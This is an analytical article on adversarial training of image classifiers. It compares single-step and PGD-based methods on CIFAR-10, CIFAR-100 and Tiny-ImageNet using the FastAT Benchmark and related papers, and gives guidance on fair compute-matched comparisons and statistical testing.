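Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the leading scores overstate how well the networks would do on new images. They compared images in a network's feature space and found that the large synthetic datasets are closer to the test set than the original training images are. The test images that gained most from synthetic data also had the closest matches. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. The researchers call this an implicit information advantage, because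 the networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images.

The third result is weaker than it looks because picking the 1% requires access to the test images, which gives the network information that is not available in ordinary training. The result shows which images help most on this test set, but a developer could not use this selection method to get the same robustness from a small dataset.

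The similarity could also arise without the generator having seen the test images. A generator that has learned the CIFAR-10 distribution well will, over millions of samples, produce images close to almost any test image. Pan and colleagues attribute the similarity to this process. If they are right, the scores fairly measure accuracy on more images of the same kind, but it is still unclear how well they reflect accuracy on images from other sources.

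Some older evidence bears on that doubt. Croce and colleagues attacked the networks in the 2021 Model Zoo on other datasets with the same ten classes, including CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on these datasets. But the comparison predates networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of images from newer generators, for which the problem would be worst. Repeating the comparison with those networks would test the doubt directly. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Pan and colleagues.

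The dispute affects how far free training, FGSM-RS, GradAlign and YOPO trail the leading networks, but not their own scores. None of their rows lists generated images, whereas every network above 58.09% on the CIFAR-10 list trained on extra images, and most of those networks used generated ones.

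## Comparing over twenty methods under one recipe

RobustBench entries differ in network, data and schedule, so comparing their scores does little to isolate the effect of the training attack. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, holds those factors fixed by training over twenty methods in one codebase with the same recipe. It also records GPU time and peak memory alongside accuracy. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less compute. Whether that is true depends on which of the benchmark's two PGD-AT rows is the baseline.

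### The recipe and the methods

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are ResNet-18s, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks are PreAct ResNet-18s. All of them train for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255, using only the dataset's own training images. The learning rate rises to a peak and then falls, and every run uses strong label smoothing. From each run, Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint that does best under PGD-10 on held-out training images. They test it against PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and CR Attack, and report averages over three seeds.

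The CIFAR tables have 21 rows. Two are PGD-AT with and without weight averaging, one is free training, and the other 18 are single-step methods, several of them variants of each other. Apart from FGSM-RS and GradAlign, the single-step methods that matter most here work as follows.

- N-FGSM, as Teymourian and colleagues summarise it, adds more random noise than FGSM-RS and leaves out the clipping.
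- FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. It also penalises the distance between the network's predictions at that starting point and after the attack.
- FGSM-RS-CS adds ConvergeSmooth to FGSM-RS. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who describe the algorithm in the supplement to *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, designed it to stop the training loss from jumping between epochs.
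- NuAT puts the differences between clean and attacked logits for a whole minibatch into one matrix, with a row per image, and penalises the sum of the matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm).
- LIET tries to remove the clues about the correct label that an FGSM perturbation contains. Every few minibatches it computes an FGSM perturbation of a plain grey image for each class. Before attacking a training image, it adds or subtracts the perturbation for that image's class at random.

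LIET comes from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which Pan and Yao wrote with two colleagues. They also developed FGSM-UAP, which starts its attacks from a perturbation shared between images. It appears in the benchmark in three versions, so four of the 19 low-compute methods are their own.

### Results

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over seeds.

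| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| Free training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
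| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |

The next table adds clean accuracy, training time in minutes and peak memory in gigabytes.

| Method | CIFAR-100: clean | Time | Memory | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | Time | Memory |
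|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 59.11% | 112 | 1.31 | 51.37% | 476 | 4.47 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 57.62% | 117 | 1.39 | 48.07% | 476 | 4.56 |
| Free training | 48.98% | 33 | 1.39 | 36.06% | 138 | 4.57 |
| FGSM-RS | 49.00% | 34 | 1.39 | 43.91% | 135 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 34 | 1.39 | 47.50% | 136 | 4.56 |
| GradAlign | 54.61% | 94 | 2.01 | 45.43% | 599 | 6.76 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 44 | 2.52 | 47.89% | 187 | 18.57 |
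| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 31 | 1.95 | 43.63% | 167 | 6.64 |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 52 | 1.90 | 26.63% | 255 | 6.58 |
| LIET | 50.47% | 39 | 1.40 | 44.80% | 191 | 4.61 |

The times on CIFAR-10 are similar to those on CIFAR-100 because the images are the same size. PGD-AT took 116 minutes, or 117 with weight averaging, while NuAT took 49, N-FGSM 32 and FGSM-RS-CS 30. NuAT, the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, had 80.98% clean accuracy, compared with 85.35% for PGD-AT and 82.36% for PGD-AT with weight averaging.

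### Do single-step methods match PGD-AT?

On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 low-compute methods have higher AutoAttack accuracy than plain PGD-AT, although free training's lead is only 0.01 points.

With weight averaging, PGD-AT beats all 19 methods on both CIFAR datasets, leading the best of them by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.11 points. With three seeds per method, the CIFAR-10 gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The CIFAR-100 gap is about two standard errors and could be chance. The Tiny-ImageNet gap is about one standard error, so we treat it as a tie.

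Single-step training gets close to multi-step training with much less compute. NuAT took 42% as long as averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. LIET took 33% as long on CIFAR-100 and 40% as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

LIET would rank first by AutoAttack accuracy alone, but it trades clean accuracy for robustness. Its clean accuracy is about seven points below that of averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 and three points below on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is arguably the better match for averaged PGD-AT. Its robust accuracy is 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 lower on Tiny-ImageNet, and its clean accuracy is 1.0 and 0.2 points lower.

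The ranking also depends on the attack. Under PGD-50, LIET beats averaged PGD-AT on all three datasets, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 (55.97% against 54.17%). Under AutoAttack, averaged PGD-AT beats LIET on both CIFAR datasets, a smaller reversal than the one seen with SSAT.

### Which rows used weight averaging

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods, yet they list PGD-AT with and without it. Their memory figures suggest that plain PGD-AT was the exception. On CIFAR-100, it needed 1.31 GB, while averaged PGD-AT, free training, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM all needed 1.39 GB. The difference was again about 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, where images have four times as many pixels, so the extra memory is probably used for copies of the weights. A ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, which take 45 MB at four bytes each, so two copies take 0.09 GB.

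Plain PGD-AT therefore seems to be the only row trained without averaging. Pan's follow-up paper supports this, since he describes the benchmark's plain FGSM network as rescued by its averaged weights. The averaged PGD-AT row is the right baseline for the single-step methods that use averaging, because comparing them with plain PGD-AT would credit the single-step attack with a gain that comes from averaging.

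### How many passes each method made

The benchmark trains every method for the same number of epochs, but PGD-AT took 3.3 times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. Giving both methods the same GPU time would require more epochs for FGSM-RS or fewer for PGD-AT. The next section covers how that would affect the ranking.

The number of PGD steps can be estimated from the timings. The LIET paper reports both operation counts and times for nearly the same set-up. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT took 59.87 × 10¹⁵ operations and N-FGSM took 10.89 × 10¹⁵. The ratio is 5.5, or 11 passes to 2, so that PGD-AT run used ten attack steps. It lasted 354 minutes and N-FGSM lasted 74, so each of the nine extra attack steps added about 31 minutes. With seven steps, PGD-AT would have taken about 260 minutes, or 3.5 times as long as N-FGSM.

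In the benchmark, PGD-AT took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, 3.3 times on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 times on Tiny-ImageNet. These ratios fit seven attack steps much better than ten, which would give about 4.8. The 4.8 estimate assumes that fixed overhead takes about the same share of training time in both sets of runs, which is uncertain because the benchmark's runs were more than twice as fast, presumably on a newer GPU or with faster software. Anyone who reruns the benchmark should check the number of steps in the PGD-AT configuration file.

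Free training took as long as FGSM-RS, which shows that Pan and Yao gave it about twice the compute its name implies. In the LIET experiments, the two methods had the same operation count, equivalent to 200 gradient passes per image, compared with 100 for ordinary training over 100 epochs. The 200 passes could be 100 epochs with two replays per minibatch or 25 epochs with eight replays, and the time would be about the same.

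These two choices would give quite different networks. On CIFAR-100, free training had 58.29% clean accuracy in the LIET experiments and 48.98% in the benchmark, at about the same share of N-FGSM's training time. A higher replay count $m$ would lower clean accuracy like this, so the two sets of runs may have used different values. The benchmark's free-training row is hard to interpret without knowing its $m$.

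Pan and Yao's tables also have no row that uses only two or three PGD steps. Their multi-step baseline takes at least twice as long as most of the single-step methods. With averaging, PGD-2 would make three passes per minibatch, the same as NuAT, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a well-tuned PGD-2 was hard to beat at this radius.

### Differences between seeds

Collapsed runs make some of the averages misleading. FGSM-RS has a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs on CIFAR-10. Two runs at about 46.2% and one at about 36.9% would produce both its mean and its standard deviation. Plain FGSM averaged 37.28%, so one FGSM-RS run probably collapsed to about the same accuracy.

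ELLE's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is 25.27 points, the largest in the benchmark, probably because one run failed. On Tiny-ImageNet its standard deviation is only 0.21 points, and its score of 18.81% is close to N-FGSM's.

A small standard deviation doesn't always mean that a method is stable. Plain FGSM has a standard deviation of only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, yet it collapsed in all three of Pan's later runs. Averaging the weights and choosing the checkpoint produced a consistent 37% despite the collapse.

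The Tiny-ImageNet table leaves out one unstable method, N-AAER, which combines N-FGSM's noise with the AAER penalty. Pan's follow-up reports it at 8.74 ± 11.65%. If that figure came from three runs, the best of them must have reached about 22%, higher than any method in the benchmark. It more likely came from two runs, at about 17.0% and 0.5%, which would mean N-AAER collapsed in one of them.

In the LIET experiments, some of the checkpoints chosen by PGD-10 accuracy were collapsed networks. On CIFAR-10, the chosen plain FGSM networks averaged 38.66% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy of 90.98% was also a warning sign, since it was far higher than that of any network in the same experiments that had not collapsed. The benchmark publishes AutoAttack scores for every method, so readers can at least see such failures there.

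### Memory and the Pareto front

Because FGSM-PGI stores perturbations for the whole training set, its memory use rose from 2.52 GB on CIFAR-100 to 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. That is too much for a 16 GB GPU at the benchmark's minibatch size. Storing one perturbation for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 224 × 224 pixels and four bytes per value, would take about 770 GB. LIET keeps only one perturbation per class and used 4.61 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, only slightly more than FGSM-RS.

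GradAlign is too slow to count as a fast method on images the size of Tiny-ImageNet's. It took 599 minutes on that dataset, 26% longer than PGD-AT, and its robust accuracy was 1.9 points below that of averaged PGD-AT.

Pan and Yao summarise the trade-off between time and AutoAttack accuracy with a Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on both. Five methods are on the front for CIFAR-10, including FGSM-RS-CS at the fast end, NuAT in the middle and averaged PGD-AT at the robust end. The fronts for the other two datasets can be worked out from the published numbers.

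| Dataset | Method | Minutes | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | N-AAER | 29 | 22.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS-CS | 31 | 26.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 39 | 26.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT with weight averaging | 117 | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain FGSM | 135 | 14.87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 135 | 16.33% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | N-FGSM | 136 | 18.79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-UAP | 183 | 18.90% |
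| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-PGI | 187 | 19.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LIET | 191 | 19.88% |

Being on the front is only weak evidence that a method is worth using. Plain FGSM and FGSM-RS are on it for Tiny-ImageNet only because they finished less than a minute before N-FGSM, which is 3.9 points more robust than plain FGSM and 2.5 points more robust than FGSM-RS. FGSM-UAP takes 35% longer than N-FGSM and is 0.11 points ahead, which is less than FGSM-UAP's standard deviation. Without the methods that depend on such small differences, the front contains N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and LIET, and the last two take about 50 minutes longer. The front also leaves out memory use and clean accuracy. LIET uses much less memory than FGSM-PGI, but FGSM-PGI has higher clean accuracy.

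Averaged PGD-AT is not on the Tiny-ImageNet front because LIET leads it by 0.11 points. A slightly different set of seeds could put it there.

### One recipe, but separate settings for each method

The benchmark's program loads one configuration file shared by all methods and another for the chosen method. The shared file removes differences in schedule and augmentation. But each method's own settings, such as a penalty weight, still need tuning, and a value chosen on one dataset can fail on another.

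NuAT shows how much this can matter. It is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, but the worst of all 21 rows on CIFAR-100 and the worst in the Tiny-ImageNet table. Pan and Yao say that rankings are broadly preserved across datasets, but NuAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO are large exceptions. GAT, which compares clean and attacked predictions in a similar way to NuAT, fell from 49.15% on CIFAR-10 to 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet, and FGSM-PCO fell from 48.52% to 11.24%. Averaged PGD-AT was at 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet.

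The LIET experiments allow a check on these numbers, because they also ran for 100 epochs with a one-cycle schedule, averaged weights and PGD-10 checkpoint selection. On CIFAR-10 the two sets of AutoAttack scores agree to within 0.25 points for averaged PGD-AT, N-FGSM, GradAlign, FGSM-PGI, NuAT and LIET. That is good evidence that the code and the scores for those six are sound. The larger disagreements are elsewhere:

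| Method and dataset | Pan and Yao | LIET paper |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 48.68% |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 25.48% |
| Free training, CIFAR-10 | 44.34% | 47.43% |
| Free training, Tiny-ImageNet | 13.51% | 16.34% |
| NuAT, Tiny-ImageNet | 10.20% | 19.55% |
| Plain FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 37.28% | 0.00% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT was nearly level with LIET in one set of runs and almost ten points behind in the other, most likely because the penalty weights differed. Pan found in his follow-up that his own method scored only 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet with a nuclear-norm penalty weight of 4.0, which had worked on CIFAR-10, but 20.47% with a weight of 1.0. NuAT's low score in the benchmark therefore reflects the penalty weight more than the method.

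On CIFAR-10, 15 low-compute methods beat the plain PGD-AT baseline, but that baseline was also over four points stronger in the earlier runs. Only seven of the 15 would still beat the earlier version, by at most 1.4 points.

The ranking also changes with the shared recipe. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they trained for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM reached 44.54%, free training 44.37%, GradAlign 43.92% and FGSM-RS 42.80%, all within two points of each other. In the benchmark, N-FGSM and GradAlign are more than three points ahead of free training, whose score is nearly the same in both comparisons. Repeating the benchmark with a second recipe would show how much a method's rank depends on the recipe.

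### A method tuned on the benchmark

Pan's follow-up in November 2026 used the same protocol and is the strongest challenge so far to averaged PGD-AT. He added the weight reset to a single-step method that combines NuAT's penalty with a squared difference between clean and attacked logits. Each step needs three forward passes, and a CIFAR-10 run takes about half as long as PGD-AT. AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45 ± 0.20% on CIFAR-10, 27.15 ± 0.04% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47 ± 0.11% on Tiny-ImageNet.

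On CIFAR-10 the method ties with averaged PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower, at 79.7%. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 0.25 points. Pan tried at least 11 combinations of the two penalty weights on CIFAR-100 and compared them by AutoAttack accuracy, apparently on the test images. Averaged PGD-AT had no such search, so a lead this small is not convincing.

The Tiny-ImageNet lead is 0.70 points, several times its standard error, and Pan tried only a few settings on that dataset. This is the best evidence under the benchmark's protocol that single-step training can surpass multi-step training with the same averaging. However, the result comes from three seeds, and nobody has tuned the PGD-AT baseline in the same way. The reset never occurred in the reported runs on either harder dataset, so these gains came from the combination of penalties.

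Pan also checked whether the methods protect different images. For each of 16 sound networks, he ranked 500 held-out images by how well they survived AutoAttack. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82, and ranking the images by how hard they are without an attack gave 0.79. Sound networks therefore mostly fail on the same images, whatever their training method. One collapsed network had a correlation of only 0.386.

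### Other radii and other networks

The benchmark uses one radius and, for each dataset, one network. The LIET paper tested many of the same methods at twice the radius on CIFAR-10, and on a WideResNet-28-10 in single runs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.26% | 25.09% | – |
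| LIET | 50.01% | 25.22% | 27.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 22.50% | 27.17% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 15.43% | 10.00% |
| Free training | 47.43% | 0.00% | 22.20% |
| NuAT | 50.04% | 0.13% | 12.84% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 0.11% | 1.54% |
| FGSM-RS | 42.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

NuAT and FGSM-PGI come within 0.6 points of averaged PGD-AT at 8/255 but have almost no robustness at 16/255. FGSM-PGI, one of the most reliable methods in the benchmark, also fails on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. N-FGSM is two points behind them at 8/255 but still works in both of the other settings.

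These results favour LIET, whose developers changed its penalty weight, label smoothing and clipping for the larger radius. The other methods may not have been tuned as carefully. GradAlign's 15.43% at 16/255 is far below the 28.88% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured with a penalty weight chosen for that radius, although they used a weaker attack and a shorter run. Even so, PGD-AT avoided the collapse to nearly zero that can occur at a larger radius in these experiments. Its averaged version lost half its robust accuracy at 16/255 and varied by only 0.21 points between seeds.

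## Running a comparison at a fixed GPU budget

Pan and Yao's shared recipe gives every method 100 epochs, so averaged PGD-AT gets 3.7 times as much GPU time as FGSM-RS. A fixed GPU budget removes that difference and lets the number of epochs vary. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the question and the threat model: the dataset, the attack radius, and whether the aim is the best network within a given time or the quickest route to a given accuracy.
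2. Fix the network, the training images, the minibatch size, the numerical precision and the GPU.
3. Choose at least two budgets, one close to the time of a normal fast run and one close to that of a normal PGD-AT run.
4. Time each method on the chosen GPU and convert each budget into epochs, with a learning-rate schedule scaled to that length.
5. Tune each method separately at each budget, with the same number of trials, and score the trials on held-out training images.
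6. Train the chosen setting with several new random seeds and keep every run, including those that collapse.
7. Run the full AutoAttack on the selected network from every seed and save the outcome for each test image.
8. Plot robust accuracy against GPU time, with clean accuracy beside it.

### The question, the network and the clock

The ranking of methods can change with the attack radius. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, found that PGD-10's lead over single-step methods grows with the radius. Two methods that tie at 8/255 may not tie at 16/255, so a general claim about them needs runs at both radii.

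A comparison of training attacks needs the same network throughout, but someone who only wants the most robust classifier they can train in an hour or two of GPU time may do better with a larger network and a single-step attack. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with ATAS reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1.63 hours, while a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 reached 45.97% in 1.23 hours. The larger network needs more compute for every later prediction, and the choice of training method is risky because FGSM-RS tends to collapse on it.

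Some combinations of network and dataset show almost no difference between the methods. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten single-step methods. Nine of them scored between 21.5% and 22.2% under AutoAttack, and PGD-2 scored 22.2%. On PathMNIST, the same type of network scored 43.1% with PGD-2 and 25.7% with the best single-step method.

The minibatch size also has to stay fixed, even if one method then needs a larger GPU. When Teymourian and colleagues cut it from 128 images to 32, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 48.7% to 46.0% and SORA's from 48.6% to 46.4%. A method that fits into memory only with small minibatches could lose two percentage points because of the minibatch size alone.

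Teymourian and colleagues offer a good example of how to time training. They timed the core training loop without saving or loading checkpoints, repeated each measurement, and checked that no other process was using the machine and that the GPU had not slowed down from heat.

### Turning seconds into epochs

For example, dividing each of Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 times by 100 epochs gives the seconds per epoch. Dividing the budget by that gives the approximate number of epochs that fit.

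| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs in 2,000 seconds | Epochs in 7,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 19 | 105 | 368 |
| LIET | 26 | 77 | 269 |
| GradAlign | 56 | 36 | 125 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 70 | 28 | 100 |

The benchmark has results for only two of these eight cases, FGSM-RS at about 100 epochs and averaged PGD-AT at 100. Robustness in the other six cases is unknown, and the 100-epoch scores cannot be used as estimates of it. The times apply only to the benchmark's GPU, which Pan and Yao do not name, so anyone who repeats the comparison has to measure them again.

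The budget also has to cover validation, which adds about 10% to the compute of FGSM-RS. If the published times exclude validation, 2,000 seconds is enough for about 95 epochs of FGSM-RS instead of 105, while PGD-AT loses less than one epoch.

*Make Some Noise* reports that a PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM. That ratio leaves out the weight update, and with the update included, N-FGSM gets 5.5 times as many epochs as PGD-10 at equal compute.

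The weight-averaging decay should be among the settings tuned at each budget, along with the learning-rate schedule. The benchmark's weight average covers about 5% of a 105-epoch run but 19% of a 28-epoch run, so in the shorter run it would include many weights from a stage when the network was still improving quickly.

A budget should be an upper limit, because some methods get worse with more training. FGSM-RS would probably collapse or overfit if trained for all 368 epochs that fit in 7,000 seconds, so a shorter run may be better. Another option is to train three networks for 100 epochs each, which takes about 5,700 seconds, and keep the one that performs best on held-out images, provided that the validation attack can detect a collapse. If each run has a one-in-three chance of collapsing and the runs are independent, all three collapse about 4% of the time.

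The lower budget would also suit PGD-2, which the benchmark does not include. Based on its pass count, a PGD-2 epoch should take about 29 seconds, so 2,000 seconds would allow roughly 70 epochs.

### Published runs near a matched budget

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of averaged PGD-AT, run for about 28 epochs, with a single-step method given the same training time. N-FGSM's 100-epoch run took 1,941 seconds and reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. The closest short multi-step run, 30 epochs of PGD-10 by Teymourian and colleagues on the same type of network, reached 46.46%, but it used a different recipe and would need about 3,000 seconds on the benchmark's GPU. Averaged PGD-AT trained for 2,000 seconds could plausibly score above or below N-FGSM.

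For short runs, Wong and colleagues' timings favour FGSM-RS over PGD-7 at about 12 minutes. Long runs have no such matched pair.

Free training and PGD-2 come closest to matching in compute. In Teymourian and colleagues' runs, free training used 80 passes per image and PGD-2 used 90.

| Dataset and network | Free-8: clean | Free-8: AutoAttack | PGD-2: clean | PGD-2: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
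| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 77.53% | 42.23% | 83.78% | 42.30% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.62% | 44.28% | 87.27% | 42.69% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 50.28% | 19.54% | 58.65% | 20.72% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 53.23% | 20.99% | 62.96% | 22.29% |
| PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | 70.35% | 31.62% | 83.49% | 40.84% |

PGD-2 was 6 to 13 points more accurate than free training on clean images in every row. Free training was clearly more robust only on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, by 1.6 points. PGD-2's 12% extra compute is too little to explain that gap in clean accuracy, and its step size was not the best known. At this budget, a short multi-step run looks like the better choice.

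Huang and colleagues also compare free and fast training at roughly matched compute, using ImageNet at a radius of 2/255. Training a ResNet-50 on two GPUs took 108 hours with free training, 115 with FGSM-RS and 120 with ATAS. AutoAttack accuracy was 40.80%, 43.58% and 46.01%, respectively, and clean accuracy rose in the same order. They used the step sizes from the original papers for the baselines but chose a separate constant for ATAS on ImageNet, so tuning may explain part of its lead. They did not have enough compute to run PGD-10, so the comparison lacks a multi-step baseline.

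### The price of tuning

For someone who needs one usable network, the expected GPU time is

$$C = G \cdot S \cdot T + \frac{T}{1-q},$$

where $G$ is the number of settings tried, $S$ the number of seeds per setting, $T$ the time of one run and $q$ the probability that a run with the chosen setting collapses. The second term assumes that the researcher notices a collapse only at the end of the run. With a check that catches it after a fraction $f$ of the run, the term becomes $T\,(1 + fq/(1-q))$.

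Suppose a researcher tries five step sizes for FGSM-RS with three seeds each. At 1,902 seconds per run, the search takes 28,530 seconds. If one run in three collapses, the final network takes another 2,853 seconds on average, bringing the total to 8.7 hours. One averaged PGD-AT run with published settings takes 7,027 seconds, or just under two hours. FGSM-RS saves time only if the researcher trains at least seven networks with the same settings.

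The collapse rate in this example is a guess based on one apparent failure in three benchmark runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 91%, so the second term is very uncertain.

If PGD-AT needs the same search, the 16 runs take 31 hours and fast training is again 3.6 times quicker. The outcome therefore depends on whether PGD-AT works with its default settings on a new dataset, as it did in Teymourian and colleagues' runs on PathMNIST. Their 27-setting search for SORA took 1,620 passes per image on CIFAR-10 alone, as much compute as five PGD-10 runs of 30 epochs. SORA needs this search only once if its settings carry over to other datasets.

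Some methods hardly need a hyperparameter search. Huang and colleagues tried nine settings of ATAS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 45.01% and 45.60%. At 0.30 hours per run, the nine settings took 2.7 hours, longer than two PGD-10 runs. They reported the default setting's 45.38% rather than the highest score, which is good practice.

Failing to tune a baseline can be much more harmful. For free training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report 36.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Teymourian and colleagues report 42.10%. Teymourian and colleagues lowered the maximum learning rate to 0.04, as Wong and colleagues recommend. A new method that beat the lower result by five points would still be worse than the higher one.

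Equal tuning effort is easy to define at a fixed budget because every trial takes the same time, so giving each method the same number of trials also gives it the same GPU time. But the trials have to be useful. Teymourian and colleagues list ten settings of AAER on PathMNIST, but three gave identical scores and another six produced a network that always predicted the same class, so the search effectively tried three settings.

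Even a modest comparison could occupy one GPU for more than a week. Training four methods at budgets of 2,000 and 7,000 seconds per run, with nine tuning trials and five final seeds for each method at each budget, takes 504,000 seconds, or 140 hours. Running AutoAttack on the 40 final networks might add 40 hours, at roughly an hour per network. Researchers with less time should drop methods before seeds or tuning trials.

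### Test images and sampling error

A robust accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ test images has a 95% interval of about

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point. For the same score, the interval is ±1.2 points on PathMNIST's 7,180 test images and ±3.1 points on a sample of 1,000 images. On ImageNet-100, SORA scored 18.56% on 5,000 images, with an interval of ±1.1 points. It led AAER by 1.4 points there, and the interval for that difference would be ±1.5 points if the two networks had been tested on different images.

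However, both networks face the same test images, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first network withstands the attack and $c$ the number on which only the second does. Images on which both succeed or both fail carry no information about the difference. The gap and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

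The fewer images the networks disagree on, the smaller the gap that the test can detect.

| Share of 10,000 images on which the networks disagree | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | ±0.3 points |
| 5% | ±0.4 points |
| 10% | ±0.6 points |
| 20% | ±0.9 points |
| 50% (unrelated networks) | ±1.4 points |

Pan found that sound networks tend to fail on the same images, so a paired comparison should help a great deal. But a gap of 0.4 points between two networks is significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 420 images. For a gap of 0.1 points the limit is 26 images, which is unrealistic for two separately trained networks.

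With several seeds, a researcher can average each image's outcomes over the seeds of each method, subtract one average from the other, and compute the standard error of the 10,000 differences. Step 7 saves the result for every image because this paired test can't be run from published averages.

### Seeds and what their spread measures

The spread between seeds measures how much the score changes when the same recipe runs again with different starting weights, data order and random perturbations. It does not include the sampling error above, because all seeds use the same test images, so a method with a standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds still has an uncertainty of about a point on new images of the same kind. It also leaves out chance in the tuning search and the effects of a different recipe or software version.

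Averaged PGD-AT leads NuAT by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10. An ordinary t-test across seeds gives a p-value just under 0.05, so the lead would probably hold in new runs on the same test images. It might not hold on a new test set, because a single pair of networks has a margin of error of ±0.6 points if they disagree on a tenth of the images.

Detecting small gaps takes many runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level requires about 6 runs per method for a gap of 0.4 points, 17 for 0.2 and 64 for 0.1. At 2,000 seconds per run, testing for the 0.1-point gap takes 71 GPU hours for two methods. A gap that small is rarely worth the compute, so it is sensible to report a tie.

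A few seeds also give a poor estimate of the risk of collapse. If all three runs succeed, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If all ten succeed, the limit is 26%. The mean and standard deviation are poor summaries when only some runs collapse, so a paper should either list every run or report the number of collapses and the average of the other runs separately.

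Papers also compute the "±" differently. Judging from the averages that include collapsed runs, with three runs Teymourian and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by three, while Pan and Yao divide by two, the usual choice for a sample. Dividing by three gives a standard deviation 18% smaller.

### Drawing the plot

The plot should show each seed as its own point at the GPU time its run used, including collapsed runs with robust accuracy near zero. A logarithmic time axis keeps the short runs readable. A line for each method, drawn through its best setting at each budget as chosen on held-out images, shows where one method overtakes another.

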